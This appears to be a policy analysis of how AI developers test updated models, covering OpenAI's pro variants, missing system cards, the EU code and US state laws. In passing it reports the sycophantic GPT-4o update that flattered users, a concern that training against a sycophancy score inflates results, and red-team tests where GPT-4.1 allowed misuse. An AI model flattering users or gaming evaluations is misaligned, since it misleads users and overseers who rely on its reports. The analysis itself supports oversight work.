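These figures compare GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, not with the version that OpenAI withdrew. Scoring the withdrawn version would have helped check the test itself, because a test that gave it a normal score would be no use for catching similar faults. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same kind of scoring produced the published results, they may look better than users' experience, much as the thumbs-up ratings did in April. The A/B figures are somewhat more reassuring because they come from real conversations.

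### More computation per answer: o3-pro

A developer can also make a model more capable without retraining it. OpenAI released o3-pro on 10 June 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s newest reasoning model o3-pro surpasses rivals on multiple benchmarks* (2025) reported that the new model would reason for even longer than o3. OpenAI published no separate system card for o3-pro, but said it used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card.

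Some pro variants make several attempts at a problem in parallel and pick the best. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a correct answer is roughly:

chance = s × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

Here p is the chance that one attempt is right, n is the number of attempts, and s is the chance of picking a right answer when there is at least one. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts would succeed about 62% of the time with ten attempts and a 70% chance of picking a right answer when there is one. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

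Overall, o3-pro seems to have improved only a little on o3. Epoch AI's *o3-pro* gives both models 147 on the institute's general capabilities index. The pro variant did better on a test of long texts (97% to 89%) and slightly worse on ARC-AGI-1 (59% to 61%). These scores support OpenAI's decision to rely on the o3 results, although none of these tests measures dangerous abilities.

Critics objected at the time. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, argued that the company calls these documents "system cards" because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should say so. Zvi Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro's own results on the charts, since they would presumably differ from o3's.

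### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

The argument resumed after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 with a system card for only the Thinking model. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research and cyberattacks. They found no published safety results for Pro and said they would bet that OpenAI had not tested it as thoroughly as Thinking.

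They found the problem by accident, when their AI assistant ran a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The run cost $6,000, and the scores were noticeably higher. When they tried to check the result, they found no system card for GPT-5.2 Pro. They guessed that for about two months, until Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, it had been the strongest public model on biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons.

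Mahajan and the co-author thought it "highly unlikely" that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI runs filters around its models. They worried that outsiders would underestimate what the best available systems could do, and that other releases would follow the same pattern.

Their benchmark comparison doesn't quite support the main claim. It shows Pro ahead of Google's and Anthropic's best models on most tests, for example 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2 against 77.1% and 68.8%. But it leaves out GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model that OpenAI had tested, and Pro's margin over that model matters more here than its margin over rivals.

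After readers commented, the two added a correction at the top of the post. They wrote that Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro, and that others had already pointed this out. They acknowledged that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software around it rather than a separate model, and that they should have looked into this sooner. They stood by their recommendations because the whole system could still be meaningfully more capable than the model alone. OpenAI charged far more for Pro and listed it separately for software developers, which suggested that the company thought so too.

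According to one commenter, OpenAI probably reasoned that if the underlying model is safe even when an attacker builds software around it, it is also safe with OpenAI's own software around it. An attacker could do something similar by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having another model choose the best answer. Some evidence supports this. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, and the ordinary GPT-5.4 matched that when testers counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts was right.

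This argument is sound if the tests on the underlying model were demanding enough. A test that met Version 2's standard, with the strongest settings and the best available software, should already show roughly what a pro variant can do. For GPT-5, OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. This is equivalent to a pro variant that makes 12 attempts and always picks the right one, so it is a generous estimate of such a variant's ability. A biology test that scores only one answer per question gives no such margin.

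The dispute is therefore about how OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, rather than whether Pro is a new model. OpenAI could have settled it with a sentence in the system card stating whether the tests for dangerous abilities used parallel attempts, and how many.

### The biological tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro

OpenAI had given almost exactly this explanation in the GPT-5 card seven months earlier. The card described gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking run with parallel computation. OpenAI considered the safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the pro variant and did not repeat most of the tests. It made an exception for biology because the model was close to the High threshold there and parallel computation could raise some scores.

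This is a sensible way to decide which tests to repeat, because a modest gain matters only near a threshold. Here the test results were unlikely to affect much, since OpenAI had already decided to treat GPT-5 as High in biology with or without the parallel setting, but they could still show how much the setting added.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI should have run biological tests on o3-pro. SecureBio found that gpt-5-thinking performed about as well as o3. On SecureBio's virology test, for example, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%. If gpt-5-thinking was close enough to the threshold in August to justify testing the pro variant, o3 had probably been close enough in June. Testing also mattered more in June, because OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and a higher score for o3-pro could have meant it needed stronger safeguards.

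| Variant | Release | Published safety results for the variant itself |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | None, with a reference to the o3 card |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | August 2025 | Biological tests |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | None that the critics could find |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None that the critics could find |

OpenAI may have run tests on the last two without publishing them. Mahajan and the co-author proposed that one to three people at an existing organisation should run a standard set of tests on every major model released without a substantive card. They would start as soon as the model was public, so they would test the version on sale, at the settings customers use. The main obstacle was the cost of computation, but Mahajan and the co-author thought funders would be interested.

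### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

Whether any of these rules applies depends first on which models they cover. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025, at almost the same time as Version 2 of its framework, and promoted it as much better than GPT-4o at programming and following instructions. It published no system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

In Version 2, OpenAI gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term. It also promises to publish results for "major deployments" without defining that term. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety tests of powerful new models.

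OpenAI was probably right that GPT-4.1 posed no catastrophic risk, given that o3 had stayed below High. But a system card also covers everyday safety, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to get around its rules. A new model can be worse in these areas even if it is far from the frontier. CyberScoop reported on tests by SplxAI, an AI security company, in which GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse.

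SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated cases with the same instructions for both models. OpenAI had advised customers that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit instructions, so part of the difference may come from the set-up, though following that advice did not help in SplxAI's tests. As a security company, SplxAI also has an interest in finding faults. But OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1, so customers had no official results to compare with SplxAI's.

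A definition based on capability makes sense for expensive tests, such as those that take biologists weeks. But it is a poor reason to publish nothing, because developers can afford to run the automated tests for refusals and jailbreaks on every model.

### Re-tests of models already in use

Outsiders can re-test an updated model only if they know it has changed. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that the company never silently changes the models it offers to software developers, except for the version of GPT-4o that is updated along with ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). A tester could therefore return to most of OpenAI's models months later and find them unchanged, but not the one that had caused the trouble in April.

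Developers still rarely publish a full re-test after an update. The nearest example from 2026 is the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, in which OpenAI compares the new model with earlier ones. OpenAI notes that the earlier models' scores come from their latest versions, so they may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. OpenAI did the same in the GPT-5 card, so it does re-test older models, at least when it needs to compare a new model with them.

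These comparisons appear only when a successor launches, which may be months after the update, and they don't show which update changed a score. To trace a change, a reader would have to find the older card and check that the test was the same.

OpenAI also seems to have added a new test to the GPT-5 card after the model's release. The card is dated 7 August 2025, but it includes a test from a 2026 paper, on whether the model can control its written reasoning when told to. If so, OpenAI could add the results for each update in the same way, with the date and the version tested.

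## Legal duties to re-test: the EU code and US state laws

Until August 2025, developers largely wrote their own re-testing rules and could drop them at any time. The European Union then imposed legal duties on developers of the most advanced models, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws too. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice must complete a full risk assessment before releasing an update that undermines its earlier case for the model's safety. The three states require a public report on any "substantially modified" model, but largely let developers decide which models that covers.

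### A voluntary code for binding duties

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most advanced models, which could harm public health, safety or society across the EU. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties.

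Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't sign may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The drafters wrote that even following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The European Commission's (2025) list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as less well-known firms such as Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

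The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model, or order a recall. The public may not hear about the milder steps, because EU law protects the confidentiality of what developers send to the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI.

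### When developers must assess risk

Under the code, signatories run two kinds of assessment. The first is a "lighter-touch" test, such as an automated one, run at certain triggers throughout the model's life. The triggers can be based on time, training compute, stages of development, who has access, computation per answer, or the tools a model can use. Each developer chooses the triggers but has to justify them in its safety framework and show that framework to the AI Office. Anthropic's old rule of testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute would qualify, and a much looser rule might too.

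The second is a full assessment in four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk, including by testing the model.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

Developers must do a full assessment before putting a model on the market, when a change undermines the earlier conclusions, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. They need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

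The testers must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the attackers they are considering. In its report, the developer compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model when its abilities are fully drawn out. This comparison brings back part of the paired method that OpenAI had dropped three months earlier, though developers compare levels of risk and not just two test scores.

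The code does not require developers to test the exact checkpoint they release. In its glossary, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the least restricted and the widely used ones. Developers must leave a safety margin for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability. The drafters evidently expected the tested version to be somewhat behind the released one. They did not put a number on the margin, whereas Anthropic had done so in 2023.

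Signatories must keep monitoring a model after release. They have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version, its chain of thought and the least restricted version. A developer normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. If signatories do this properly, it could address the checkpoint gap better than another week of testing before launch, because the evaluators would be testing the version that people use.

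### Which changes require a new report

Before release, a developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. Samwald and colleagues list examples:

- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer
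- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- better test methods, or other evidence that the earlier assessment was materially wrong

The list covers several kinds of change that developers' own rules missed. One is more computation per answer, which is how o3-pro differs from o3. Another is a change in what a model "tends to do", which could include a change in behaviour without any gain in skill. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was such a change, although OpenAI would have had to update a report only if the flattery affected a systemic risk. The code includes public mental health among the areas to consider when looking for such risks.

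The deadline depends on what prompted the update.

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A new model | Full assessment before release, and the report by the time of release |
| The developer changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier case, and releases the change | Full assessment and updated report before the change goes on the market |
| An incident, a new test method or another outside development undermines the case | "A reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of it |
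| Nothing has undermined the case, but the model is among the developer's most capable | An updated report at least every six months |

The developer then has five business days to give the AI Office access to an updated report. It can take up to 15 business days longer to deliver a new or updated report if the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. A model can therefore be on sale for about three weeks before the Office has the test results.

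Developers can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. The first exception applies only if the model's capabilities and behaviour "have not changed" at all. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes this exception more loosely, as covering models that have not *materially* changed. This difference matters when a developer adjusts its product every few weeks.

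"Materially" is also the deciding word in the duty to update after a change, and the drafters did not define it.

### Lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models

The whole procedure would be of little use for smaller or weaker models, so a developer can compare a model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

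For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Second, its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. Third, the developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

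A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluators, before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer does not have to publish a summary of its report either, but it still sends the AI Office a full report, including the reasons for the comparison. If the reference model is later found to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the duties it skipped.

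This is a sensible way to save effort on a small distilled model. It is riskier for an update to a large model, because lightweight benchmarks mostly measure skill, and two versions with equal scores can behave very differently. The third condition would exclude an update that behaves differently only if the developer had already noticed the difference. The reference model can also be a weak starting point, since a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's assessment.

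### Twenty business days

Under the EU code, testers should also have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results, and "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most" risks and methods. This applies to both the developer's own team and outside evaluators.

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, eight months after the EU duties took effect. Those six weekdays are less than a third of the guideline's 20 days. OpenAI may still have followed the code, because the 20 days are an example rather than a minimum, and they include preparation that evaluators can do before they receive the model. SecureBio already had its benchmarks, but six days left little time to probe two checkpoints by hand. The guideline could have helped an evaluator ask for more time, though it could not force OpenAI to agree.

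### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

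Post-training can therefore bring a model under the law. If a developer used 9.6 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 0.5 × 10^25 for later training, the total is 1.01 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The law counts physical computation rather than effective compute, so a more efficient method can produce an equally capable model that stays below the threshold.

A developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Smaller developers have to report little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent of outside testing.

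The legislature did not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so the public may never learn what standard they use.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and summarise the assessments it made under that framework, but does not prescribe any particular test. If the framework calls for new tests only after an "unexpectedly significant" gain, as OpenAI's does for incremental updates, the law penalises breaking that rule but does not make it stricter. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish,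 but must explain the removals as far as they safely can.

A developer can also change its definition. If it makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that this term has no definition either. Zhu found that developers left many past changes unexplained, so some may treat a looser definition as too minor to need a justification.

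### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the text published by the New York State Senate, the computing threshold and the rule on modified models match California's almost word for word. The main addition for re-testing is that large developers must describe "in detail" their procedures, including how they identify a substantial modification.

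New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, and the office might use that power to require clearer definitions of modification. The two states already have different rules for how large developers report the risks of models in internal use. Both set a default of every three months, but a developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, while in New York the office has to agree to it.

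Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California considered requiring independent audits from 2030, but SB 53's supporters removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York's final act also leaves out audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

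| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 (final version) | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Public report on a substantially modified model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

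Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from transparency to verification, but an audit of compliance is not a test of the model. An auditor could show that a developer ignored its own definition of a substantial modification, which outsiders rarely could. But if the definition is so narrow that no update meets it, the developer may pass the audit without re-testing anything.

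### A worked example: two more months of post-training

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU code releases a model on 1 September 2026. The model solves 20% of the tasks in a test of cyberattack skills. After two more months of post-training it solves 40%, and the developer wants to release the new version in Europe and California on 2 November. The developer's framework covers both sets of rules, much like the example METR (2025) wrote for developers to copy.

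During those two months, the developer has to run the EU code's light tests only at the trigger points it has chosen. Monthly tests would reveal the gain in October, but tests triggered only when training compute quadruples would not.

Once the developer knows about the gain, it has to decide whether the gain undermines its earlier case. Suppose it regards the cyber risk as unacceptable at 60% and keeps a 10-point margin. The new score is below 50%, so the developer could argue that its case still holds. If it had set the limit at 45% with the same margin, the new score would exceed 35% and the case would fail. Even with the higher limit, the developer would have trouble calling a doubling immaterial, because the EU code gives further post-training as an example of how a material change comes about.

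If the gain is material, the developer must finish a full assessment and update its report before the release. Testers who start on 2 November and take 20 business days will finish on 27 November. The developer can't avoid using outside evaluators for cyber risk by calling the new version similarly safe, because the cyber score has risen too much. It could still avoid using them for biological risk on that ground if the biological scores have not moved.

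If the developer decides the gain is not material, it can release the new version on 2 November without a full assessment. The six-monthly update would be due by 1 March 2027 if the model is still among the developer's most capable. The exception for unchanged models would not apply, so the AI Office would learn of the new score up to four months after the release.

In California, the developer applies its own published definition. It must publish a transparency report by 2 November if that definition includes any large gain on a dangerous-capability test, but it doesn't have to report on the update if the definition includes only new base models. In either case, it must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so continuing to quote the 20% score as if it described the current model would be unwise.

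| Duty | What depends on the developer's judgement | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|
| EU: light tests during post-training | The choice of triggers, which it must justify | Usually nothing |
| EU: full assessment before releasing the update | Whether the gain undermines the earlier case | At most a summary, without commercial secrets or details that would weaken the safeguards |
| EU: six-monthly update | Whether the model is still among its most capable | At most a summary |
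| California: transparency report | Whether its own definition covers the update | A report with summarised results, or nothing |
| California: compliance with its framework | How to read its own rules | The framework, but rarely the evidence of compliance |

Outsiders might find the doubled score anyway. An evaluator given free access to the released model under the EU code could run the same test on both versions if the old one was still available.

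### Flexible or fixed rules

Developers argue that regular reports take safety engineers away from research and produce redundant paperwork when a model's risks have not changed. They would rather report after major shifts in risk. They also say norms for outside testing are still developing, and some models are too sensitive to share without strict limits. Repeated testing does take substantial time. If each of the five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year had needed 20 business days of testing, OpenAI would have spent about 20 weeks of the year on full assessments of one model. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its three-month schedule.

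Defenders of the EU code think developers need a common minimum. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's standard far beyond current industry practice and notes that it applies to significant updates as well as new models. Critics of flexible wording add that a developer has a commercial interest in finding its own update insignificant and usually holds the only evidence that could show otherwise. Missed deadlines, such as Anthropic's in 2024, are also easy to detect, but a developer that misjudges what is "material" may never find out.

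The developers are right about full assessments, which are expensive and would often repeat earlier findings. Their argument is much weaker for automated tests, which take little staff time. The EU's drafters already separate the two, but they let developers choose when to run the automated tests. Requiring these tests on every version before release would have revealed the doubled score in the example, whatever triggers the developer had chosen.

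A fixed threshold for the full assessment would be harder to write. A rule based on doubled scores would apply to a rise from 1% to 2%, which may mean nothing, but not to a rise from 50% to 90%. Someone therefore has to judge when a full assessment is needed, but that need not be the developer alone. If lawmakers required the developer to send the regulator the light-test scores for each version, the regulator could ask for a full assessment even when the developer saw no need for one.
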